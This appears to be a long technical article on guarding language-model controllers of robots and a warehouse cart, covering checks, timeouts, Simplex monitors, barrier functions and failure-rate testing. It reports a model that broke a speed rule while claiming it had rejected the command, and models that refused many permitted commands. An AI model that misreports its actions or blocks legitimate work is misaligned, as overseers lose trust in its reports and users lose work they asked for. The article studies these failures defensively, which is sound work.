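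Some changes, such as a box being loaded onto the cart, are easier to describe than to calculate. CaP-Agent0, a robot-control system covered in The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, has a module that describes changes in the scene as text. An image-based description can also be wrong, so a scale under the load would be a better check if the cart had one.

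The software should use the same kind of check to decide when a task is finished. In October, Artificial Analysis tested language models on physical robot arms. In one run, a model kept adjusting a tower it had already completed until the task failed. Code that compared the tower with the goal after each movement could have ended the run before that happened.

### Letting the model answer "unknown"

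The model's answer format should allow "unknown" for every value and every decision. Code can also set a value to "unknown" when a reading is missing or too old, which doesn't depend on the model answering "unknown" when it should.

"Unknown" must lead to a definite, safe action. The cart could stop, take new readings and call the model again. After a second "unknown" it could call a worker, since otherwise it might repeat the same measurements indefinitely. If the cart is moving when a value becomes unknown, simple code has to take over and stop it.

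Stopping too readily also wastes time. Suppose a stop for new readings takes 5 seconds and always shows whether the aisle is the right one, while entering the wrong aisle wastes 2 minutes. The stop saves time on average only when the chance of being wrong is above 5/120, or about 4%. A possible collision justifies stopping at a far lower probability.

The model's estimate of how likely the cart is to enter the wrong aisle may be as unreliable as its answer. The team can instead estimate this probability from logs by counting how often the cart entered the wrong aisle when a particular reading was missing. If that happened in 1 of 10 cases with no floor marker in view, the software should treat the location as unknown whenever no marker is visible, however confident the model's answer sounds.

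## Checks, timeouts and fallback controllers

Ordinary code can reject, alter or replace a model's command before it reaches the cart's wheels. This works even if the model assigns high confidence to a wrong command, because the code doesn't depend on the model to detect its own errors.

One line of code can apply a speed limit correctly every time, but a language model given the limit in its prompt may not. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested four small, older models in text-only sessions of 100 commands. Each model operated a humanoid robot under five numerical rules, such as a limit of 30% of full speed when a person was within a metre. With the full conversation in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini broke the rules 3.8 times per session on average. Once, with a person 0.6 metres away, it moved the robot at 50% speed but output text stating that it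 had rejected the command. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke no rules under the same conditions, but it usually refused to move the robot at all when it should have slowed it to 30%.

Newer models may follow such rules better, but they would also have to be much faster. The three cloud models took a median of 3.7 to 5.9 seconds per command, while the rule for a disconnected camera allowed half a second.

### From the answer to the wheels

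Suppose the cart's control code runs 50 times a second and never waits for the model. An answer passes through five layers:

1. The format check rejects an answer that has no speed or gives a route that isn't on the list.
2. Range and rate limits restrict the speed and how much one answer can raise it.
3. The state check compares the answer's conditions, such as "the cart is at the entrance to aisle 5", with the latest measurements.
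4. The timer rejects a plan based on measurements that are too old.
5. The fallback controller, simple code that engineers have tested thoroughly, takes over if there is no acceptable plan.

One cycle could look like this:

```
every 0.02 seconds:
    s = latest measurements

    if an answer has arrived:
        log(answer)                            # before any check alters it
        if well_formed(answer)                 # 1. format
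           and 0 <= answer.speed <= 1.5:       # 2. range
            answer.speed = min(answer.speed, s.speed + 0.5)   # 2. rate
            plan = answer

    ok = conditions_hold(plan, s)              # 3. current state
         and now - plan.measured_at <= 2.0     # 4. timer
         and now - s.measured_at <= 0.1

    if ok:
        speed = min(plan.speed, safe_speed(s))
    else:
        speed = 0                              # 5. fallback: brake

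    send(speed)
    reset_watchdog()
```

The function `safe_speed` gives the highest speed from which the cart can still stop in the clear space ahead. When the program starts, the plan is to stand still.

The range check rejects an out-of-range speed instead of clamping it to the nearest permitted value. Clamping is reasonable for an answer of 1.6 m/s, but if the model writes 15, something has gone wrong, and full speed is a poor guess at the correct value. The rate limit prevents a single wrong answer from taking the cart from a standstill to full speed.

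The two-second limit starts at the measurement, so it includes the time the model takes to answer. If the software calls the model once a second and each call takes 0.8 seconds, a plan is 0.8 seconds old when it arrives and 1.8 seconds old when the next one replaces it. If one call fails, the plan passes the limit before another arrives, and the cart stops. A three-second limit would tolerate one failure, but the cart could then travel another 1.5 metres on an old plan.

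Conditions can also become false after the software accepts an answer, so the code checks them every cycle. *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026) uses the same principle for cars. At each step, its software checks whether the slow model's plan still fits the traffic. If it doesn't, the software switches to a verified fallback action within one step.

The last line resets a watchdog, a separate hardware timer that applies the brakes if it runs out, for example after 0.1 seconds. If the program crashes or gets stuck, it no longer resets the timer, so the cart brakes. Bajrami and colleagues needed this kind of independent limit. In an early run, Gemini called the robot's stop function hundreds of times without finishing its answer, which left the robot unresponsive. They then limited the model to 20 calls per command, a limit it later reached 21 times.

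### When no answer comes

Stopping on a timeout suits the cart in most places. Other machines need a different response, and even the cart sometimes does.

| Response | Reasonable when | Dangerous when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the last command | The measured clear space covers the wait and the stop | A person is nearby, or the last command was to turn |
| Slow down | Less speed gives more time to react | The machine needs speed to stay up, or is crossing traffic |
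| Stop | A stationary machine is harmless | The machine is flying, balancing or halfway through an action |
| Hand over | Someone is ready and has time to act | The machine will do harm before that person understands the situation |

Continuing with the last command or plan is safest where nothing can collide. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) describes a radio-network controller whose fast part continues with the last validated plan when the language model times out. The cart, by contrast, can hold 1.5 m/s for at most 1.58 seconds before it has to brake, given 4 metres of clear space ahead.

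That calculation assumes that the obstacle stands still. Standard safety-distance calculations assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. If someone 4 metres away walks towards the cart at that speed and the cart brakes immediately, it stops after 1.5 seconds and 1.125 metres. The person walks 2.4 metres in that time, leaving a gap of 0.475 metres. If the cart holds its speed for 0.2 seconds before braking, they collide before it stops.

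Slowing down gives the cart more time to react but keeps it in dangerous places for longer. Crossing a 4-metre forklift lane takes 2.7 seconds at full speed and 8 seconds at 0.5 m/s. If the lane is clear, the cart should therefore finish crossing before it stops.

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback controller has to keep it flying. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a fallback that flies the aircraft in a circle already known to be free of obstacles.

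Walking robots have a similar problem, because cutting the power makes them fall over. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) therefore had a watchdog command a Unitree G1 humanoid to stop walking and keep its balance. They cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each, and it reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. The results are encouraging, but twelve trials are too few to rule out a fall rate as high as about 22%. The robot's balancing software, which nobody has certified, also has to keep working throughout the stop.

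A humanoid robot in mid-step may have to put its foot down before it can stop. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines the set of states from which the stop controller can reliably reach a stable posture. A robot outside that set may fall even if the stop command arrives immediately.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping halfway through a physical action can create risks. A robot arm that freezes while pouring a hot liquid keeps pouring. Gill-Lakhowal recommends agreeing in advance on an acceptable way to end each action early, then withdrawing permission at random moments in tests to see whether the robot ends the action that way. A team can test timeouts the same way by disconnecting the model at random points in simulated runs.

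Handing over to a person usually works only after the machine is safe. A cart at full speed travels 15 metres in the ten seconds an operator might need to look at the screen and understand the problem, so it should stop before it alerts the operator.

### The Simplex architecture

A fallback controller has to take over while it can still prevent the accident. Suppose the cart is approaching a pallet. Let *d* be its distance from a line half a metre in front of the pallet, *v* its speed and *a* its strongest deceleration, 1 m/s². The cart can still stop before the line if

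h = 2·a·d − v² ≥ 0

This condition is the stopping-distance formula, d ≥ v²/2a, in another form. Hobbs and colleagues use the same condition for a car driving towards a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit it yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

The Simplex architecture combines an unverified advanced controller, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that chooses between them. At each step, the monitor predicts where the advanced controller's command would take the machine. If the simple controller could still recover from there, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, it applies the simple controller's command.

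Suppose the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds and the model keeps the cart at 1.5 m/s. When *d* is 1.30 metres, the next step would reduce *d* to 1.15 and *h* to 0.05, so the monitor allows it. The following step would reduce *d* to 1.00 and *h* to −0.25, so the monitor applies the brakes. The cart needs 1.125 metres to stop, so it comes to rest 2.5 centimetres before the line.

With real sensors and brakes, the cart covers another 0.525 metres during the 0.35-second sensing and braking delay, so the monitor must switch earlier, no later than when *d* is 1.65 metres.

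*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says engineers first proposed the Simplex architecture to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as fundamental to Simplex that the simple controller doesn't have to be able to do the advanced controller's job. For example, a cart's brakes can keep it from hitting a ladder even though they can't find a detour.

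The system also needs a rule for returning control after a switch. In the traditional design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). A cart that worked this way would need a worker to restart it after every obstacle. But if the monitor returned control as soon as *h* allowed, the cart could alternate between driving and braking several times a second. A latched switch avoids this by keeping the simple controller in charge until a separate condition is true, for example that the cart has stopped and the aisle has been clear for two seconds.

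The same design can stop a pilot from flying an aircraft into the ground. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 fighter passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, using a manoeuvre that engineers had verified in advance. The system didn't have to identify why the pilot was flying towards the ground, and a monitor for a language model can likewise work without identifying why the model is wrong.

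### Control barrier functions

Simplex does nothing until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function uses the same kind of safe region but intervenes gradually. It limits how quickly *h* may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −k·h

The constant *k* determines how early the intervention begins. When *h* is large, the cart may approach the pallet quickly. When *h* reaches zero, it must not fall any further. If *u* is the cart's acceleration, *d* falls at the rate *v* and *v* rises at the rate *u*, so dh/dt = −2·v·(a + u). The condition then becomes a limit on acceleration:

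u ≤ k·h/(2v) − a

The filter sends the proposed acceleration if it is below this limit and the limit itself otherwise. In this sense, it changes the command as little as possible. If the model tries to hold 1.5 m/s and *k* is 1 per second, the two methods respond as follows at different distances:

| Distance to the line | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Barrier function | Simplex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
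| 3.5 m | 4.75 | 0.58 m/s² | No change | No change |
| 2.0 m | 1.75 | −0.42 m/s² | Brakes gently | No change |
| 1.5 m | 0.75 | −0.75 m/s² | Brakes harder | No change |
| 1.125 m | 0 | −1 m/s² | Brakes fully | Brakes fully |

Each row assumes the cart is still moving at 1.5 m/s. In practice, the barrier function would start to slow it at about 2.6 metres, so it would be slower in the later rows. With *k* at 5, braking would start at about 1.4 metres and be more abrupt.

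A robot arm moves in several directions at once, so its filter has to search for the safe command closest to the proposed one. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites earlier work that applies such filters to the movements of VLAs to avoid collisions. The search can fail, so *Physical AI* (2026) lists a fallback among a filter's requirements, along with fresh measurements that have known error limits.

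Samani and Atkeson (2026) emphasise in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* that a filter blocks only the violations its model can predict. If a wet floor halves the cart's deceleration, the stopping distance doubles to 2.25 metres, but both methods would still use 1.125 metres and let the cart get too close. They also can't protect a pallet that the sensors miss.

### What a bounded error guarantees

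Filters limit the effect of a wrong command on the machine. The stability template of Du and Chan limits the effect of a wrong setting, provided that the controller responds smoothly to its settings and large errors are rare. It also requires input-to-state stability, which means that with ideal settings the fast controller keeps the machine near its target, and a small disturbance moves it only a small distance away. The machine should then stay within a band around its ideal behaviour. The cart's speed controller is a simple example. Suppose it changes the speed at the rate K·(θ − v), where θ is the model's target speed. If θ differs from a constant ideal value θ* by an error δ, then

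|v(t) − θ*| ≤ e^(−K·t)·|v(0) − θ*| + largest |δ| so far

The first term is the initial speed error, which dies away. The second is the lasting effect of the model's errors. If the target is never off by more than 0.2 m/s, the speed eventually stays within 0.2 m/s of the ideal.

The band's width also depends on the time between calls, because the ideal setting can change while the controller holds the old one. If the cart should be slowing by 1 m/s every second, a target speed that was correct when it took effect is 1 m/s too high a second later.

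Du and Chan call this a template because each system needs its own proof, with its own assumptions about the controller, the distribution of errors and the timing of calls. The limit on the model's error is the hardest assumption to establish. Models can be confident when they are wrong, so their output probabilities don't measure the true error rate. Du and Chan call finding such a limit the "single most important open theoretical problem in the field".

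The cart's range check keeps targets between 0 and 1.5 m/s, so the error can never exceed 1.5 m/s. But stability within such a wide band doesn't prevent a collision. Near a pallet, a barrier function is more useful because the speeds it allows depend on the distance to the pallet.

A smaller limit would usually hold only with some probability per call, so the model may still exceed it during a long run.

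### A software build pipeline

Most of these precautions also apply to systems with no moving parts, such as a build pipeline, which automatically tests each proposed change to a program and prepares it for release. In *AI in the Pipeline*, published by USENIX, Rao (2025) describes what happened when he added a language model between the tests and the human review.

The pipeline's running time rose from about 8 minutes to between 18 and 22. The model flagged a software library as unused, although the code clearly used it, and recommended a JavaScript testing tool for a project that wasn't written in JavaScript. Reviewers felt obliged to deal with every suggestion.

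Rao moved the model out of the main sequence, so it commented only after a change had passed its tests. Conventional code-checking tools then tried to confirm each comment, and the software labelled any comments they could not confirm as advisory. He also added a circuit breaker, a rule that switches the model off when its cost or latency exceeds a threshold and keeps it off until somebody resets it.

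The article's circuit breaker script doesn't do all of this. It calls the model, waits for the answer, and only then checks whether more than 30 seconds have passed. If the call hangs, the script never reaches the check. A separate timer that ends the call after 30 seconds would solve this. The script also leaves the model switched on for the next change, because it skips only the current answer.

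The printed validator also has a gap. It checks a complaint about an unused library only if the comment contains the exact words "unused import", so the article's own example, "The import 'pandas' is unused", would get through. The scripts may be simplified versions of the ones Rao used, but both mistakes are easy to make in a real guard. A team should test its guards with the failures they are meant to stop, including a call that never returns.

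### Valid, timely and wrong

A command can pass every check and still be wrong. If the model sends a warehouse cart to aisle 6 for a box in aisle 5, the command can be correctly formatted, on time and within the speed limit, and the path can be clear. The cart's software could catch the mistake by looking up the box's location in the warehouse database, but if the database always has the location, the model shouldn't be choosing the aisle.

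Using a second language model as a judge is risky unless somebody has measured how often it accepts wrong answers. Samani and Atkeson cite an experiment in which GPT-4, now a very old model, judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It rejected only 1 of the 55 valid plans, but accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. A newer judge may do much better, but it can still make the same mistake as the model it checks if the two had similar training.

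Guards can also be so strict that the model is no longer worth using. In a simulated version of Bajrami and colleagues' test, a larger local model, qwen3:30b, avoided breaking any rules by refusing 62% of commands.

Suppose obstacles block the cart 20 times a day and a worker takes 2 minutes to clear each one, so the cart loses 40 minutes a day. Consulting the model takes 20 seconds per obstacle and sometimes produces a usable detour. If the fallback still has to call the worker in 15 of the 20 cases, the cart loses about 37 minutes a day, only 3 fewer than without the model. If it has to call the worker in 18 cases, the daily delay rises to about 43 minutes, which is longer than without the model.

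People may also switch off a guard that interferes too often. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot predicted that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single unnecessary pull-up. The designers therefore ranked "do not interfere" above preventing collisions in the system's requirements.

Good results from the whole system can hide how badly the model performs alone. In the block-rearranging experiment, GPT-4's first plan was valid for 40 of 100 problems. After a conventional program checked its plans and sent back the errors for revision, GPT-4 had valid plans for 88 problems. The cart's code logs each answer before any check can change it, so the team can count how often the checks intervened.

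## Estimating the failure rate before launch

Besides how often the checks intervene, the warehouse manager has to know how often the cart as a whole will fail, preferably before it starts work. A failure rate is the number of failures of a defined kind divided by a stated unit of exposure, such as a call, an hour or a delivery. The cart's team can estimate it in five steps:

1. Define each failure and its severity.
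2. Choose the unit of exposure.
3. List the conditions the cart will meet and how often it will meet them.
4. Fix the highest acceptable rate for each failure.
5. Test the whole loop with the clock running, and count.

The team should finish the first four steps before it sees any results. People who have just watched the cart brush against a shelf twice are tempted to decide that this doesn't count as a collision.

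### Deciding what counts as a failure

Two people who watch the same run should agree on whether it failed. The definitions in AA-Robotics-Sim, the November humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, are precise enough for that. In the coffee task, the robot succeeds if it gets at least 150 millilitres of water through the filter and spills no more than 5%.

A check at the end of a run can miss harm along the way. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a benchmark task in which a robot cooks bacon. The bacon counts as cooked once its temperature has passed a threshold, so burnt bacon passes, and the robot doesn't have to turn off the stove. The paper proposes judging the whole run instead. Some events must never happen, such as the robot touching a person. Others are acceptable if the robot corrects them in time. For example, it might have one minute to close a refrigerator.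 When GPT-6 Astra put away groceries in a simulated flat, it left the refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes. The door was shut by the end, so a check of the final state would have missed this.

For the cart, the definitions might be:

| Failure | Definition | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact with a person | Any touch while the cart is moving | Injury |
| Contact with an object | Any touch outside the loading point | Damage and an inspection |
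| Wrong shelf | The cart reports arrival more than 1 metre from the box | About 2 minutes lost |
| Obstruction | The cart stands in a forklift lane for over 10 seconds | Delay and some danger |

Each failure needs its own rate, because a single total would treat an injury and two lost minutes as equal.

The checking software can also be wrong. The same paper describes a task that asks a robot to put three condiments into a box. The software marks the attempt as a failure unless two of the bottles stand upright, a requirement the instruction doesn't mention. Using a model as the judge is not a safe alternative. The paper cites vision-language models that judged delicate assembly work with at most 60% balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Testers should therefore use contact sensors and position logs to determine whether the cart failed, and a person should review a sample of the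 verdicts.

### Calls, hours or deliveries

Which of two models appears safer can depend on whether failures are counted per call or per hour. Suppose one model answers every second and causes a collision once in 100,000 calls, while another answers every five seconds and causes one in 50,000. The second model causes twice as many collisions per call but fewer per hour, about 0.014 compared with 0.036 for the first.

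Failures per hour can also mislead, because a cart that never moves has no collisions. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a talk page about the robot leaderboard PhAIL, reports tests of four open-source vision-language-action models on the same equipment. The robots went about four minutes between human assists, and the best model worked at 5% of a person's pace. At that pace, a robot does in four minutes what a person does in 12 seconds.

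The cart's team could measure contacts per hour of driving and wrong shelves per delivery, and publish both rates with the number of deliveries per hour.

### Conditions and their frequency

A failure rate depends on both the model and the conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 AA-Robotics-Sim episodes. That same month, according to Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), both Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam. The exam has ten real workplace scenarios, such as making milk tea and working a till.

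Logs from the existing carts show how often each condition occurs. The team can then test the rare ones much more heavily than they occur and weight the results afterwards. With one-hour runs, hypothetical results might look like this:

| Condition | Share of hours | Runs that fail | Contribution to the overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet aisles | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| People nearby | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
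| Blocked aisles | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |

The overall failure rate is 0.38% per hour, and more than half of it comes from 1% of the hours. Testing only in quiet aisles would have given 0.1%, and an unweighted average of the three rows would have given 7%.

An untested condition can add up to its full share of operating hours to the failure rate, because every run in it might fail. If blocked aisles make up 1% of the hours and the team never tests them, they alone could account for all the failures allowed by a target of one failed hour in 100. Old logs can also miss conditions. For example, staff may have kept the existing carts out of a loading bay that the new ones are supposed to enter.

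### Fixing the acceptable rate

The acceptable failure rate depends on how serious the failure is. A cart that goes to the wrong shelf once per eight-hour shift loses two minutes, or 0.4% of the shift, which a manager might accept in return for carts that find their own way around obstacles. Contact with an object needs a lower limit, and the existing code's record is a sensible starting point.

The earlier target of 2.8 wrong answers per million calls gives a 99% chance of an hour without one. That target makes sense only if a single wrong answer can do real damage. When the system comes into contact with people, the acceptable rate is lower than any practical test can demonstrate.

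### Running the whole loop against the clock

In a closed-loop test, the model runs in real time and its outputs affect the measurements it receives next. Recorded measurements don't respond to the model's outputs. If the model answers "left" where the cart in the recording went right, the next measurement still comes from the right-hand aisle, so the test can't show where the mistake would have led.

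A simulator can keep the time correctly even if the simulation itself runs slowly. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* proposes that the machine carry on under its previous command for as long as the model takes, without counting the time the computer needs for physics and graphics. For the cart, one cycle would go as follows:

1. The software sends the measurements to the model and starts a stopwatch.
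2. The model answers after, say, 2.4 seconds.
3. The simulator advances by 2.4 seconds. The cart follows its old plan, people keep walking, and the guard code runs 50 times a second.
4. The cart receives the answer.

The simulator can pause during the second step as long as the third makes up the time. The results then depend on how busy the model's server is during the test, so the team should test at the hours when the carts will work and record every latency. Some tests instead advance the clock by a fixed amount per token, as the Real-Time Reasoning Gym did. This makes results easier to reproduce but leaves out network and queueing delays.

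### Counting with and without the guards

The test software should record separately whether each answer is late, invalid, wrong or unsafe, because one answer can have several of these faults and the remedies differ. For example, a faster server reduces the number of late answers but not wrong ones.

The team should run the same starting situations with the guards on and again, in simulation only, with them off. The log from a guarded run can't replace the unguarded run, because once a guard has braked the cart, all later measurements differ from those the model would otherwise have received.

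The guards' failure rate needs to be estimated separately. If the model gives one unsafe command in 1,000 and the guards miss one unsafe command in 1,000, about one command in a million is unsafe and gets through. Showing that the guards are this good takes about 3,000 unsafe commands without a miss. At one call a second, the model would need about 35 days to produce that many, but a script can send 3,000 prepared ones at the same rate in 50 minutes. The prepared commands should resemble the model's real mistakes. The one-in-a-million estimate assumes that the model and the guards fail for unrelated reasons, which isn't true if both rely on the same dirty sensor.

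The existing deterministic code should be tested on the same cases as the language model. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (Bahrpeyma and Reichelt, 2026) argues that a language model meant to replace a trained controller in a factory should be compared with it under the same observations, hardware, deadlines and safety constraints. PhAIL's makers add that both systems should run in the same session, without the operator knowing which is which, so that neither benefits from a change in lighting or the operator's help.

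Matching the cases also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the model fails 8 of 1,000 cases and the old code fails 20, with 5 in common. The 5 shared failures don't help determine which is better. Of the other 18 cases, the model fails 3 and the old code fails 15. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

### What a clean test proves

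If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The team needs to test without a failure for three times as long as the interval it wants to claim. For example, to show that the cart goes to the wrong shelf at most once per shift, the team needs three shifts without that error.

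For 2.8 wrong answers in a million, *n* has to be about 1.07 million calls, or 12 days at one a second. If the test does contain failures, the limit rises and the test has to be longer:

| Wrong answers in the test | 95% upper limit | Calls needed to show 2.8 in a million | Time at one call a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.07 million | 12 days |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.69 million | 20 days |
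| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.25 million | 26 days |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 3.75 million | 43 days |

The team has to choose the row before the test starts. If it extends the test after every failure until the results meet the target, a model that misses the target gets several chances to pass.

A model that meets the target can still fail such a test. If its true failure rate is exactly 2.8 in a million, it has only a 5% chance of completing 1.07 million calls without an error. If the rate is a tenth as high, the chance is 74%. A team that plans a 12-day test therefore needs a model whose failure rate is about a tenth of the target, or the team will probably have to start again.

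### Why a million calls may be one trial

The rule of three requires independent trials, and calls within one run aren't independent. They share an aisle, the lighting and the history in the prompt, and errors tend to follow other errors. If one warehouse in 50 has a glass door that the model mistakes for an open aisle, a 12-day test in a single warehouse has a 98% chance of missing the problem, however many calls it includes.

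It is safer to use the run as the unit of testing. Each run is one hour of driving from a fresh start, with a new layout, new traffic and an empty history. A run fails if it contains any wrong answers, so ten in a row count as one failure. The team can then directly test whether an hour of driving has at least a 99% chance of being error-free. If 299 runs all pass, the team can be 95% confident that at most 1% of hours contain an error.

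Those 299 hours contain 1.08 million calls, almost the same number as before, so counting runs requires almost no extra driving. The result also no longer depends on the calls being independent. The runs do have to differ, though. If all 299 use the same ten layouts, they can largely rule out a bad hour in those layouts, but the model could still fail in up to 26% of all layouts, the upper limit for ten trials without a failure.

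When some runs fail, the team may still want a failure rate per call. It can calculate a 95% confidence interval for that rate by resampling whole runs. The team draws 299 runs at random from the test runs, allowing repeats, calculates the rate, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the rates form the interval. Resampling single calls would ignore the clustering of failures within runs and make the interval too narrow. The method doesn't work when the test had no failures, because every resample then gives a rate of zero.

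A hundred simulated carts could finish the 299 hours in about three. But if they all call the same server, the measured latencies will reflect the load of a hundred carts.

### Sixty-one successes in a hundred

Treated as 100 independent attempts at the same job, GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes in AA-Robotics-Sim give a 95% confidence interval of about 51 to 70%. The test actually consists of ten tasks with ten episodes each, and the results are extremely uneven:

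| Tasks | Successes |
| --- | --- |
| Toy piano, abacus and conveyor | 30 of 30 |
| Laundry | 0 of 10 |
| The other six | 31 of 60 |

The average is an equally poor forecast for someone who wants a robot to do laundry and someone who wants it to fit parts on a conveyor.

It isn't much better as a forecast for a new task. Artificial Analysis chose the ten tasks to cover four groups of skills, so they are not a random sample of the jobs a buyer has in mind. Even if they were, the unit of analysis would be the task, and the interval for the average success rate would be at least as wide as 39 to 83%.

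Even a perfect score of ten successes in ten episodes is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The ten episodes of a task also all started from the same copy of the notes that the model wrote during practice, so a single bad note or lucky discovery could change the results of all ten. Measuring this effect would require repeating the practice as well as the episodes.

Artificial Analysis' headline score includes partial credit, so Astra scores 71.0 rather than 61. Fable 5.2 gains even more, scoring 57.5 with 43 successes. Partial credit helps developers see progress, but a failure rate has to come from the successes alone.

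### Succeeding every time

Two similar-sounding measures of repeated attempts can give opposite impressions. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is often written pass@k, and the chance that all *k* succeed is often written pass^k. Anthropic describes what a general chat model can do "on a good run", such as putting a plate on a stove. In the underlying tests of direct control, the best model succeeded in 5.5% of attempts. If every attempt had that chance, at least one of five would succeed about 25% of the time, and all five would succeed about once in two million.

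A control loop needs the second measure, because nobody can pick out the good runs afterwards. For a task with *c* successes in *n* trials, the estimate is

pass^k = [c·(c − 1)·…·(c − k + 1)] / [n·(n − 1)·…·(n − k + 1)]

This is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain only successes. With 9 successes in 10 trials and *k* = 3, it is (9·8·7)/(10·9·8), or 70%.

The team should calculate the chance of *k* successes in a row for each task and then average the results, because raising the overall success rate to the power *k* gives a different answer. Astra's overall rate of 61% would give a 0.7% chance of ten successes in a row. But in the same 100 episodes, Astra succeeded all ten times on three of the ten tasks, so the measured figure is at least 30%. The higher figure reflects a robot that is dependable at a few jobs and hopeless at others. Such a robot is much more useful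 than one that occasionally fails at every job, because the owner can choose which jobs to give it.

Playground counts dependable tasks in a similar way. The share of tasks in five robot benchmarks on which the leading policy succeeds in at least 80% of attempts grew from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. That is very fast progress, but an 80% success rate is still low for a loop that runs unattended, because a robot that only just reaches it has an 11% chance of completing ten attempts in a row.

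Long tasks need to be tested at full length. The error rate can rise during a run, so multiplying results from short runs isn't reliable. Repeated attempts should also start from varied situations, since replaying one recorded input measures only how consistently the system responds to that input.

### Thirty repeats on real robots

Ember-0, the two-armed robot test on which GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, uses a more careful protocol. According to QbitAI, the robotics company XDOF runs each of 16 tasks 30 times on six identical stations, which can complete all 480 trials in one day. People label the steps, failed grasps and collisions.

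Running more trials of each task gives a more precise estimate of its success rate. The success rate for picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% with GPT-6 Astra to 90% with GPT-6.2 Astra. With 30 trials each, the confidence intervals are about 3 to 26% and 74 to 97%, so the improvement is clear. With only ten trials, nine successes would have given an interval of about 60 to 98%.

Ember-0 also shows how quickly a measured rate can go out of date. The models tested before GPT-6.2 Astra failed all 143 valid attempts at spreading out a T-shirt, so by the rule of three, their combined success rate was at most about 2%. That limit was correct for the models XDOF had tested, but GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded at the task. Each new version needs a new test because it may perform worse as well as better.

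According to QbitAI, the labelling also filters out hardware deviations and random disturbances. This is right for comparing models, but if a worn gripper drops the bread after launch, the cart has failed whether or not the model was to blame. The cart's team should therefore keep such failures in the total and label them by cause.

Thirty successes in a row don't show that failures are rare, because the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. At 480 trials a day, it would take 62 days to show that the failure rate for one task is no higher than 1 in 10,000, and about six years to show that it is no higher than 2.8 in a million. Most of the trials therefore have to be simulated, though tests on real robots can confirm that the simulator is realistic.

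### What a test environment can hide

Most simulators pause while the model computes. On the benchmark RoboDojo, a standard episode contains 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement, but *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports an average computing time of 55 minutes, during which nothing in the simulated room changes. When the researchers built a kitchen in which time kept passing, Astra watched an egg and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took 8 seconds, but the burner wasn't turned off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg was charred.

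Simulated mistakes are also cheap. With demonstrations to study and up to ten times the usual number of steps, Astra exceeded 95% on several simulated benchmarks and reached 81.9% on RoboDojo, about three times its success rate with the normal limit. It often failed, noticed and tried again. On eight real robots, the results depended heavily on the task:

| Task on real robots | Successes |
| --- | --- |
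| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth, on one arm | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

The hardware limited the number of retries. When a robot pressed too hard against a table, it triggered a protective stop that usually ended the trial. Both attempts at collecting flowers ended when the torso overheated. The finger joints of one robot hand stalled and reached 62 °C. No simulator in the study modelled these effects.

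The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of real hardware, because the real robots also had no demonstrations to work from, and such guidance can matter a great deal. One pair of robot hands failed all three grasping attempts without grasps that a person had prepared, but succeeded in all three with them. The gap also doesn't appear in every task, since picking up rigid objects worked about as well on real robots as in simulation.

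Some evidence favours simulators. NVIDIA reports that its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, ranks robot policies much as the real-world benchmark RoboArena does. This helps a team choose between two models, but it isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, because the two rankings would be identical even if every model failed ten times as often in reality as in simulation.

Tests without a robot can miss similar problems. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested software agents in an environment that changes while they work. GPT-5 had the best overall score, 42%, yet failed the tasks that depended on time. GPT-5 is now an old model, but the result shows that a model can score well on average and still fail the time-dependent tasks that matter to a control loop. Bhamidipaty and colleagues concluded from their simulated robot tests that text-only tests can substantially overestimate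 how safely a model will control a robot.

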